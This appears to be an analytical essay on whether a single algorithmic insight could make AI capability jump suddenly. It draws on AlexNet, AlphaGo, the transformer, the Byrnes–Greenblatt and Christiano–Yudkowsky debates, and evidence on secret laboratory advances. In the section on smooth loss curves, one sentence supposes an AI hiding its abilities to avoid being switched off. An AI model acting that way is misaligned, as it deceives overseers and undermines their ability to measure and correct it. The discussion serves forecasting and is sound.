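To equal ten years of progress at the slower rate, a single insight would need to provide a gain of about 60 billion×. The formula doesn't cover insights that let AI do things older methods couldn't do with any amount of compute. Forecasts of an enormous jump usually depend on such an insight.

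### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. According to its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, jumps of more than about ten years are rare. The researchers had verified about five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. Computer chess had a smaller jump in 2007, worth a little over five years.

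The page doesn't give the number of technologies the researchers checked, so we can't calculate a probability from the five cases. Very large jumps do happen, though. In 2020, AI Impacts reported ten advances that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress on some measure.

AI Impacts also considered the argument that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, which researchers might find in very few steps, each bringing a large gain. It judged this argument weak because society has invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps that earlier searches had missed.

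A jump on a technical measure may not have an equally large practical effect. For example, nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not obviously in explosive power per dollar.

AI Impacts had not checked recent AI closely for jumps. It said finding one would raise its estimate of the chance of future jumps, if people had already been working to improve the measure that jumped. AlexNet and AlphaGo are obvious candidates.

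### AlexNet and AlphaGo

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The table shows how often each year's winner left the right label out of its five guesses when trained only on photographs the contest supplied.

| Year | Winner's error rate | Reduction from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 43% |
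| 2015 (residual network) | 3.57% | 47% |

On a log scale, AlexNet's improvement equals about five years of progress at the previous year's rate, although one year is a very short baseline. No other team came close in 2012, when the runner-up had an error rate of 26.2%. But the error rate fell by even larger proportions in 2014 and 2015, so AlexNet looks more like the start of a faster trend than an isolated jump.

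AlexNet's developers trained it in about a week on existing hardware, two graphics cards made for video games. Researchers had used its central idea, the convolutional network, since the 1980s. The main changes since then were faster chips and more labelled photographs. The team published its method within months, and most of the leading entries in the next contest also used convolutional networks. At first, the gain was limited to image recognition.

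AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is a stronger candidate. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. That suggests a jump equal to up to eight years of progress at the earlier rate.

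DeepMind had rated an earlier version of AlphaGo, running on a single machine, at 2,890 points, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, one of the best older programs. On DeepMind's scale, a program with that lead would win more than 99% of games. Running AlphaGo on 176 graphics chips instead of 8 added only about 250 points, so extra hardware during play explains little of the lead. But some of the jump came from DeepMind putting far more money and staff into Go than earlier developers had.

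AlphaGo combined published methods. It used tree search to look ahead, one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Facebook was already building a similar program, and about a year after the match, Tencent's program Fine Art was beating top professionals. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that a new combination of known ideas can cause a large jump on existing hardware. However, its lead over rivals was short, and the jump was confined to one game. A jump across most intellectual work would need a much more general insight.

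### Byrnes's case for a simple algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and that whoever finds it could build superintelligence quickly and cheaply.

The main evidence that one large insight could cause a sudden jump is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. Byrnes describes it as a roughly uniform learning algorithm, made of about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, which it had not evolved to do.

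Critics might ask why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes answers that some simple ideas arrive surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases. Byrnes also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework. Byrnes concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise enormous profits.

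Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm could reach human level with about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP. At the prices one commenter quoted in 2025, that would cost about $13,000. The largest recent pretraining runs used roughly 25,000 times as much compute. Even if today's best models were already at human level, the gain would equal about four years of progress at 12× a year. Byrnes thinks they will never reach that level, and if he is right, the gain would be larger.

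Byrnes expects that going from a brain-like system's first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years. Language models became useful early because they learn to imitate human text, but Byrnes thinks this also limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, so its developers would have done most of the work by the time it could do anything that language models can't. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human was difficult, but surpassing every human took little extra research.

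Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes describes a jump that doesn't require AI to improve itself. The new algorithm would be extremely capable before it became good at AI research.

The brain shows that a powerful learning algorithm is possible, but not that it is simple or needs so little compute. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. The same commenter notes that several newer designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which may mean that learning algorithms are already close to a shared limit. Another replied that this could be a limit of the current approach as a whole. The compute estimate is the hardest claim to assess because it depends on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, which the essay doesn't defend.

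### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to the essay in detail.

| Question | Byrnes | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| What would come before the full algorithm? | Nothing that could do what language models can't | Weaker versions, perhaps combined with language models |
| How much compute would it need at first? | Very little, perhaps one gaming graphics card | A huge cluster, more than a year before one card was enough |
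| How long would it take to go from impressive to superhuman? | Up to 30 person-years of research | Probably much longer, because simple ideas can take years to develop |
| Would imitating people help? | No, it would interfere with learning | Yes, it would make early versions useful sooner |
| What would slow progress down? | Nothing obvious | Closing a gap in efficiency with the brain of perhaps 1,000× |

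Much of the disagreement is about whether an incomplete version of an algorithm would be useful. One commenter argued that evolution can keep a change only if it helps by itself, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that each did some good. By this argument, researchers who had found half of them should have a system that half works. Another commenter objected that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece, even though its inventors improved it gradually. The history of the transformer partly supports both arguments. Attention and residual connections were useful before 2017, but much of the gain came only after researchers combined them and removed recurrence.

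Greenblatt argues that developers could train an early brain-like system to imitate vast amounts of human data, even if brains don't learn that way. Byrnes replies that a person who automatically repeated what others said would understand less, and that a system trained this way would be no better than a language model. But developers don't have to copy human learning exactly. AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved by playing against itself, and a brain-like system could plausibly start the same way.

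Greenblatt also draws a different lesson from Go, where programs spent years passing through the range of human ability. Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero's method would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best human. By the earlier formula, that is 1.4 to 2.3 years of progress at 12× a year. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects each tenfold increase in compute to bring a smaller improvement, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, covering the same range would take about 38,000× more compute, or 4.2 years of progress. To cover it in one step, a single insight would have to be equivalent to at least that large an increase in compute.

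Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the future algorithm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies language models would first automate a large share of human work. The new approach would then overtake people over a year or two, using enormous amounts of compute. That would be rapid, but very different from a small team building superintelligence on a few chips. Greenblatt estimates about a 10% chance that a jump worth at least two years of progress will happen before AI can do all AI research.

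### Two readings of the history of language models

Greenblatt cites language models as evidence that a simple core doesn't guarantee fast progress. A 30-page guide could explain their main ideas, but researchers still needed many years to turn those ideas into current systems. A brain-like algorithm would probably take about as long to develop, and the brain looks more complicated than a language model.

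Byrnes could not explain well what those years of work consisted of, so he asked Greenblatt. Greenblatt pointed to the DeepSeek-V3 paper but said nobody understood the improvements since GPT-3 very well. Byrnes then wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which estimates that small changes to the learning algorithm have added less than 10× since 2018. On this view, most of the later improvement came from more compute and better data. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to need little of either, so its developers could test ideas quickly and would have few reasons to wait.

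The measurements of language models fit Byrnes's account of the small changes fairly well, but Byrnes calls the comparison weak evidence and says image recognition might look different. It does, since the efficiency records described earlier show that researchers kept finding substantial improvements for years after AlexNet, when experiments were far cheaper than they are for today's language models.

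Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree less about the past than they seem to. Greenblatt can accept that small changes to the learning algorithm added less than 10×, because scaling up compute and collecting better data also took years, and Byrnes can agree that language models needed those years. They disagree about whether the next algorithm would need the same scaling, which can't be determined from the history of language models.

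## Why might a large insight have only a gradual effect?

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about one possible future algorithm, but there are general reasons why a large insight might raise AI capability over years instead of weeks. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, and the transformer's history is a good test of several of them.

### New methods start out untuned

A new method usually competes with an old one that people have refined for years. Fifteenth-century guns did more damage than crossbows and were easier to learn, but they fired more slowly and less accurately. They needed many separate improvements before they were better in every way.

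Suppose an old method becomes twice as efficient every year. A new one starts out a tenth as efficient but improves fivefold a year, because nobody has worked on it yet. It catches up after

ln 10 / ln(5/2) ≈ 2.5 years

The efficiency of the best available method grows 2× a year until the new method overtakes the old one, and 5× a year after that. Efficiency never jumps, and anyone following both methods could have predicted the change in growth rate.

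Mixture of experts took much longer but followed a similar path, and became valuable after researchers had learned how to tune it.

An insight takes effect without delay if it fits into a system that is already well tuned. Residual connections, for example, immediately improved a 34-layer network. Developers can also do the tuning before they publish. The transformer's inventors tried many variants first, so the version that other researchers saw already translated better than its rivals.

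### Some gains grow with the size of training runs

If an insight helps more in larger training runs, developers get its full benefit only as they buy more chips. The main example is the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it grew from about 77× at 2017 compute to 352× at 2023 compute.

Josephson describes a smaller case, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer's attention step needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important several years later in much larger models, such as Google's PaLM.

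This reason for gradual progress depends on the compute arriving after the insight. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, developers would already have had enough chips to get most of the 352× in their first large training run. They would have needed some time to learn to train it at that size, but not six years. The same insight can cause a larger jump if it comes later. Developers have far more compute now than in 2017, so a similar insight found today would provide much more of its eventual benefit immediately.

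### Large ideas may need large tests

A developer needs evidence that an idea works at large scale before using it in a large training run. Josephson argues that the most valuable advances are also the most expensive to confirm, because they may look useless or even harmful in small experiments. The compute for one full-sized run would be enough for a hundred tests at 1% of that size, but only ten at 10%.

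Josephson's team ran into this problem in its own research. It had the resources to test several small components but not a full mixture of experts, so it had to judge that design from other people's results.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper that proposed the compute-equivalent gain, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer groups can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is enough to reveal many effects of scale. Both could be right, since the size of a "small" experiment grows with the frontier.

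The transformer fits Davidson's view better. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer several times more efficient than the LSTM even in tiny models, so a small experiment would have shown that it was promising, though not how large its advantage would become.

The need to test an idea at large scale also delays its effect, but doesn't necessarily make it gradual. If a developer confirms the idea in a single enormous run, the whole gain arrives at once. Progress is gradual when developers increase the scale in steps and release the results, as OpenAI did with GPT in 2018 (117 million parameters), GPT-2 in 2019 (1.5 billion) and GPT-3 in 2020 (175 billion).

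### Somebody usually builds a weaker version first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. Christiano applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. A slightly worse AGI would transform the world before the better one arrived.

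Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now grows about 2.8% a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. Christiano calls this path "slow", although growth during the four-year doubling would be almost seven times today's rate.

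Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the argument in 2021. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

A large number of researchers doesn't by itself guarantee that the second-best result will be close to the best. Suppose 100 teams each make one independent attempt, using the same three distributions as in Cunningham's random landscape:

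| Quality of attempts | Expected gap between best and second best | Effect of adding more teams |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.01 | Gap shrinks |
| Exponential, average 1 | 1 | Gap stays the same |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | About 38 | Gap grows |

In the Pareto case, the best attempt is expected to be about three times as good as the runner-up, however many teams compete. So even with many teams, Christiano's argument holds only if weaker versions are steps toward the stronger one and are useful enough that people bother to build them.

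Yudkowsky mostly uses his counterexamples to challenge these two conditions. No slightly worse nuclear bomb destroyed part of a city a year before Hiroshima, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly under its own power and control, rather than enlarging one that almost worked. On this view, AI may also be missing an ingredient without which a system is of little use.

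They argued most about the example of human evolution. According to Alexander's summary, the step from monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so a simple change could greatly improve an ability that selection hadn't favoured before. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales would rise sharply once it did, but a company that cared about profit would never have waited so long. AI developers care a great deal about usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements early.

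Yudkowsky accepted that developers would probably get general abilities earlier than evolution did. But he thought humans still showed that one design can become useful in many fields at once, since brains that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting other people could also build nuclear power plants. Alexander concluded that we shouldn't give the chimpanzee comparison much weight. That seems right, because evolution and AI companies select for such different things, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's examples from technology.

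### Jumps in separate components average out

An AI system depends on its architecture, optimiser, data, chips and many other things. If each of these improves in occasional jumps at unrelated times, the system can improve smoothly. Similarly, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, although each technique for shrinking them worked only over a limited range of sizes.

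Suppose each component has a 10% chance of improving in a given year, always by the same amount. With ten components, the total improvement typically varies from year to year by about 95% of its average. With 1,000 components, it varies by less than 10%.

Averaging over many components smooths progress less well when a few improvements are much larger than the rest. If the sizes of improvements follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, using 100 times as many components reduces the typical variation only about 4.6-fold, instead of tenfold. Averaging also fails when one component affects all the others, or when no part of a machine is useful until every part is in place.

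Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as quoted by Josephson, says leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes find ones of about 2×, and occasionally find one of about 10×. Six 1.2× improvements and one 2× improvement in a year would multiply efficiency by about 6. If a 10× improvement arrived in the same year, the total would be about 60×, or about 2.3 years of progress at the 6× rate. Averaging would smooth out the small and medium improvements, but the largest would still be visible.

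### The transformer from 2017 to 2020

Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer as a translation system in June 2017, and it came into general language use in less than three years.

A year later, OpenAI released GPT, a transformer trained first to predict the next word in a large collection of books and then on separate tasks. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score on those tasks by 5.6 points. This is one of the few direct comparisons from the time, and it suggests that the transformer had a clear but moderate advantage.

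Google's BERT followed in October 2018. It learned by filling in missing words, using the text on both sides of each gap. On GLUE, a set of nine tests of language understanding, it scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020, could attempt many tasks given only a few examples in its prompt.

The last column of the table shows how much the transformer's advantage over an LSTM should have grown since the 2017 paper. It comes from applying the scaling exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured to the developers' compute figures or, for BERT, to OpenAI's later estimate. The lower number comes from fixing the LSTM's compute at the listed amount, and the higher number from fixing the transformer's compute at that amount.

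| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth in advantage since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer, large version | June 2017 | 2 × 10^19 | – |
| GPT | June 2018 | 8 × 10^19 | 1.4× to 1.6× |
| BERT, large version | October 2018 | 5 × 10^20 | 2.4× to 3.4× |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 14× to 40× |

The calculation is rough because the exponents come from small models that predict the next token, while the first transformer translated sentences and BERT filled in missing words. But it shows how one insight can look like years of steady discovery. Growth of 14× to 40× over about three years averages 2.5× to 3.5× a year, close to the 2.7× that Ho and colleagues estimated for all algorithmic progress in language models. Most of this growth came after BERT, when developers increased training compute about 600-fold.

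### Did any trend jump in 2017 or 2018?

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer had caused a jump in graphs of AI performance. Christiano thought that it had helped significantly but that the jump was not huge compared with the gains from making models larger.

Ho and colleagues' data mostly support Christiano, though not strongly. The possible speed-up at the start of 2017 preceded the transformer paper by about six months, and the earliest GPT-type transformer in their data dates from 2018. If the transformer had caused the speed-up, it should have been at least as clear when they divided the data at the start of 2018, but the difference there was small.

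Progress also sped up slightly after 2018, whereas it should have slowed if the transformer had brought one big improvement and left only minor ones to find. When Ho and colleagues removed transformers from their data, the halving time for compute was 8.8 months, almost the same as the 8.4 months for all models. This is only weak evidence that the transformer made little difference to the trend, because the uncertainty range was wide enough to include no progress at all.

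But their method could easily have missed a jump. Their estimate for the transformer, 7.2×, equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress. Two years of progress lowers the loss by about 0.2, which is also about their formula's typical error in predicting the loss of a model it was not fitted to. A two-year jump would therefore be hard to recognise in any one model's result. Averaging many models would help, but newer models also tended to be larger, which makes the effects of architecture and scale hard to separate.

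Ho and colleagues also split the improvement from one model to another into the effects of scale and of algorithms. To do this fairly, they averaged each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Between an LSTM from 2016 and a transformer from 2018, a larger model accounted for 79% of the improvement and better algorithms for about 21%. Between that transformer and GPT-3, scale accounted for 93%.

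Ho and colleagues acknowledge that these small percentages may understate the transformer's contribution, because the calculation counts part of its benefit as an effect of scale. An LSTM would have gained less from the same increase in scale.

Progress on GLUE looks more like a jump, since BERT scored 7.7 points higher than GPT just four months later. But the tests were released only in the spring of 2018, so there is no earlier trend to compare this gain with, and we can't tell how many years of progress it represented. Both models were transformers, so that architecture can't explain the difference between their scores. BERT also used about six times as much compute as GPT and a different training task.

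On the available evidence, the transformer advanced language modelling by at most about two years when it first appeared, and much of its benefit came later.

### Smooth loss can hide sudden usefulness

Yudkowsky replies more broadly to Christiano that progress may look smooth on a measure chosen afterwards and still seem sudden to those living through it. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

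Something similar happens with tasks that have many steps. If an AI must get 100 steps right in a row and has the same chance of an error at each, small improvements in reliability have a large effect:

| Chance of an error at each step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

The error rate only halves with each row, but across the rows the AI goes from nearly useless to fairly dependable. That change still takes several halvings, so it would be sudden only if the halvings came quickly. Most jobs also include tasks of different lengths, which the AI would become able to do at different times.

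This is a good objection to treating smooth loss curves as proof that nothing surprising will happen, but it does little to support the idea that jumps come from large insights. If usefulness rises steeply near a threshold, an ordinary tweak or a slightly larger training run could take an AI past it just as a large insight could.

Alexander also describes two reasons why Christiano's economic warning signs might not appear even if the algorithms improve gradually. Regulations could keep useful AI out of the economy, as Yudkowsky expected with self-driving cars. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off could also hide some of its abilities. Either would make world output a less reliable measure of AI progress.

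### The boundaries of a crowded field

Christiano argues that progress should be gradual in fields where many people are working, but this prediction depends on how we define the field. In 1903, few people were trying to build powered aeroplanes, while many had worked on balloons and airships. The Wright brothers' breakthrough therefore came in a neglected field if we count only powered aeroplanes, but in a fairly busy one if we include other aircraft. If we can redefine the field after every surprise, the argument fits any result, so we can't use it to predict one.

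The transformer raises the same problem. To people improving LSTM language models, it came from outside, because its inventors worked on translation. But both groups used neural networks to process text, and several teams in that wider field were already trying to get rid of step-by-step computation.

One solution is to define the field in advance by its purpose, such as "predicting text with the least compute", and include every method that serves it. Christiano can then accept that single projects sometimes leap ahead and still predict that such leaps make up a small share of all progress. This prediction can be tested, and the transformer is a difficult case for it because it accounts for 72% of the gain on a log scale in the main reconstruction of pretraining progress. But much of that gain arrived as compute grew, so the transformer is stronger evidence against the claim that no single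 insight dominates than against the claim that progress is gradual.

### Insights that need little compute

Several of these reasons depend on compute being scarce. If the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects could reach human level with modest compute, developers wouldn't have to wait years for larger training runs or spend heavily to confirm that it worked. A small team could run hundreds of experiments, and a large laboratory could give the successful version thousands of times more compute almost immediately.

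Such an algorithm might still begin badly tuned, but cheap experiments would shorten that stage too. The main remaining reason to expect gradual progress would be Christiano's, that somebody would find a weaker version first. Low costs make this more likely by letting more people search, but they matter less if an incomplete version does nothing useful. Other researchers would then have little reason to notice it, and the team that found the last missing part could go from an unpromising project to a large lead.

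## Could a laboratory hold a large advance that nobody else knows of?

A team in that position might also keep its discovery to itself, and outsiders could easily miss it. OpenAI described GPT-3's size, design and training data in 2020 but withheld all three for GPT-4 in 2023. Most leading laboratories now keep such details secret. Researchers can run ablations only on components they know about. Secret methods affect test scores, but making training ten times more efficient raises scores about as much as using ten times more compute. Outsiders often know neither figure, so they often can't tell which one produced the improvement.

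Test scores can also make a large advantage look small. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a score has an upper limit, two developers eventually score almost the same even if one's effective compute keeps growing faster. In the paper's simplified model of such a test, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% takes about 90 times as much training compute. A secret 90-fold gain in efficiency could therefore raise the score by only one percentage point.

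### Amodei's compute multipliers

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, is one of the few accounts from inside a leading laboratory. Josephson quotes its figures for individual gains, which are about 1.2×, 2× and occasionally 10×. Amodei calls these gains "compute multipliers". He guessed that the combined gain was about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× his team estimated in 2020.

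If progress is 4× a year, tenfold improvements could arrive only about once every 20 months, even if they accounted for all of it. Amodei gives no examples of such improvements. He discusses reasoning training separately, as a new kind of scaling, so he may have had other advances in mind. But he doesn't claim that Anthropic or anyone else has one that its rivals lack.

Byrnes doubts the 4× figure. Over seven years it would compound to about 16,000×, and even if progress was slower at first, Byrnes thinks Amodei must believe in a total of at least 3,000×. The known improvements to transformers add up to far less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then doubles the number of chips. Connecting more chips is harder, so they run at only 40% until engineers find a way to get back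 to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5× more efficient, and the company can now do twice as much useful computation as it did originally. Multiplying the two gains would wrongly give three times as much.

In Byrnes's other example, a company buys chips that do less precise arithmetic very quickly, and adapts its training method to use that arithmetic. This lowers the price of training by a factor of 1.3. Amodei might call that algorithmic progress, but anyone tracking the price of computation would already have counted it as better hardware.

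Amodei's wording partly supports the objection, because he includes more efficient use of hardware among his examples and adds that new generations of chips have the same effect. Byrnes is still unsure and points out that Amodei knows far more than he does about training language models. Even a tenfold multiplier needn't come from a new idea, since Byrnes thinks engineering alone could make a careless first version 20 times more efficient.

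Amodei's essay also gives indirect evidence against a very large secret advance at the time. He judged that DeepSeek-V3, trained in late 2024, came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and cost a good deal less to train. If those older models had depended on a large advance that nobody else knew of, DeepSeek would have struggled to match them so cheaply, unless it had trained on their outputs. Amodei took no position on whether it had. The comparison also doesn't cover what American laboratories were developing by then.

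### Looking for secret advantages in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such advantages in models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models, and fitted the formula

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

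where y is the score after correcting for guesses, C is training compute and a is a constant. The period term measures progress that the whole field shared, and the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage. The remainder is whatever is specific to one model.

Dividing any of these terms by β, which was 0.789, and raising 10 to the result gives a compute-equivalent gain. The period term rose by 0.692 between the earliest and latest models, a shared gain of about 7.5×. By this measure, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient.

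Mertens and colleagues divided the variation in models' scores among several factors using a Shapley decomposition, the averaging method that Ho and colleagues had applied to scale and algorithms. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, and 47% was specific to individual models. The developer's identity explained between 14% and 34%, depending on which models they included.

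Compute matters much more at the frontier, where they attribute 80–90% of performance differences to it. The best model in their data was Llama 2 at first and GPT-4.5 at the end, whose estimated training compute was about 5,000 times higher. The table shows what contributed to the rise in the score, measured on the formula's scale.

| Source of the change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
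| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
| Specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency between models from the same company. Once they accounted for compute, period and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems the ratio was 186, probably because developers had trained some models specially for mathematics. Such differences could come from specialisation, distillation or errors in the compute figures, so they are weak evidence of secret insights.

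The frontier result depends heavily on uncertain compute figures. For 16 models, including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from a single website. The GPT-4.5 estimate, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is probably too high, because it is roughly eight times what Mohri and colleagues assumed for the largest pretraining runs of 2026. If it is eight times too high, compute contributed about 2.2 instead of 2.9. Overestimating a company's compute also makes its methods look less efficient than they are, which could hide a secret advance.

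Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these 16 models, and compute was still the main source of improvement at the frontier. But this check excludes proprietary models from the companies most likely to have secrets. Even with those models included, the estimate for OpenAI is so imprecise that it is almost uninformative. Its developer term implies an advantage of about 10× over small developers, but the reported standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2× to 550×.

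The result also depends on β, which was 0.467 among the 61 largest models from major developers. At that value, 5,000 times more compute accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, and the shared gain grows from 7.5× to about 50×. Compute remains the largest factor, but algorithms become much more important.

The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, because the researchers had no data on how much compute these models use for each answer. So it omits the best-known case of a large advance that one laboratory had before its rivals.

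### How long did reasoning training stay secret?

In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve some primary-school mathematics problems. In July 2024, it reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry and aimed at more advanced reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at about 4.3 months on tests where R1 reached the same score levels. Counting from the first news report, OpenAI's lead was about 14 months, although the 2023 system was presumably far from a finished product.

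Rivals knew that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write long chains of reasoning. But OpenAI hid those chains from users and did not publish its training recipe, so other developers had to work out which problems, rewards and starting models would produce the same behaviour. DeepSeek already had part of the answer in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had published seven months before o1 appeared.

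The early stages of reasoning training were also unusually cheap to copy. Amodei wrote that companies had been spending so little on this training that an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a while, any company with a strong pretrained model could catch up. He thought turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 had probably cost very little, and he expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as spending grew. An insight that was useful only with an enormous training run would probably spread more slowly.

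Some rivals may have needed much less than four months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. This is only hearsay, but it is plausible, especially if Anthropic was already working on something similar. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its real lead longer than the time between announcements.

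### How rivals find out

An Epoch AI essay describes several ways that knowledge spreads between laboratories. Researchers change employers, gossip, and reconstruct methods from hints in public documents. Rivals also benefit from learning that something is possible, because a company can put far more effort into an approach once it knows that the approach works. The essay calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that other athletes soon matched.

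AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, shows how much rivals can do with only a rough description. A small academic team knew the main features of its design but not the exact architecture or training procedure. Seven months after DeepMind presented the system, the team published its own version, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, so some of the details the team lacked evidently mattered.

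Distillation can spread an ability without spreading the method behind it. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of text to distil R1 into smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1, but only 49.1% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. Rivals can only distil a model they can use, so a laboratory could prevent distillation by keeping its best model internal, although employees could still leave or talk.

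Even a rival that learns a method on the day of its release has to train a model with it. Epoch AI suggests this takes three months, during which the leader can move further ahead. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research.

### What unreleased models did in 2026

Results in mathematics show that the leading laboratories have had models well ahead of the ones they sell. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, which it had found while testing an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August. The same month, Anthropic announced progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the then unproved conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie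 on the critical line. An unreleased Claude model had raised the proven minimum share of those zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题* (杨, 2026).

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reported that the model that produced the proof had been in training only since late August. OpenAI described the model as significantly better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, its current released system.

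The events leading up to the proof also show how quickly rumours can spread between laboratories. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on closely related problems, with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The rumours and a "step change" in its own model's performance led it to try all the open problems. Its agents had the proof by 5 September, about 88 hours after they started.

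OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it became public, but it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. In any case, the rumour was about a mathematical result and included nothing about how either company had trained its models.

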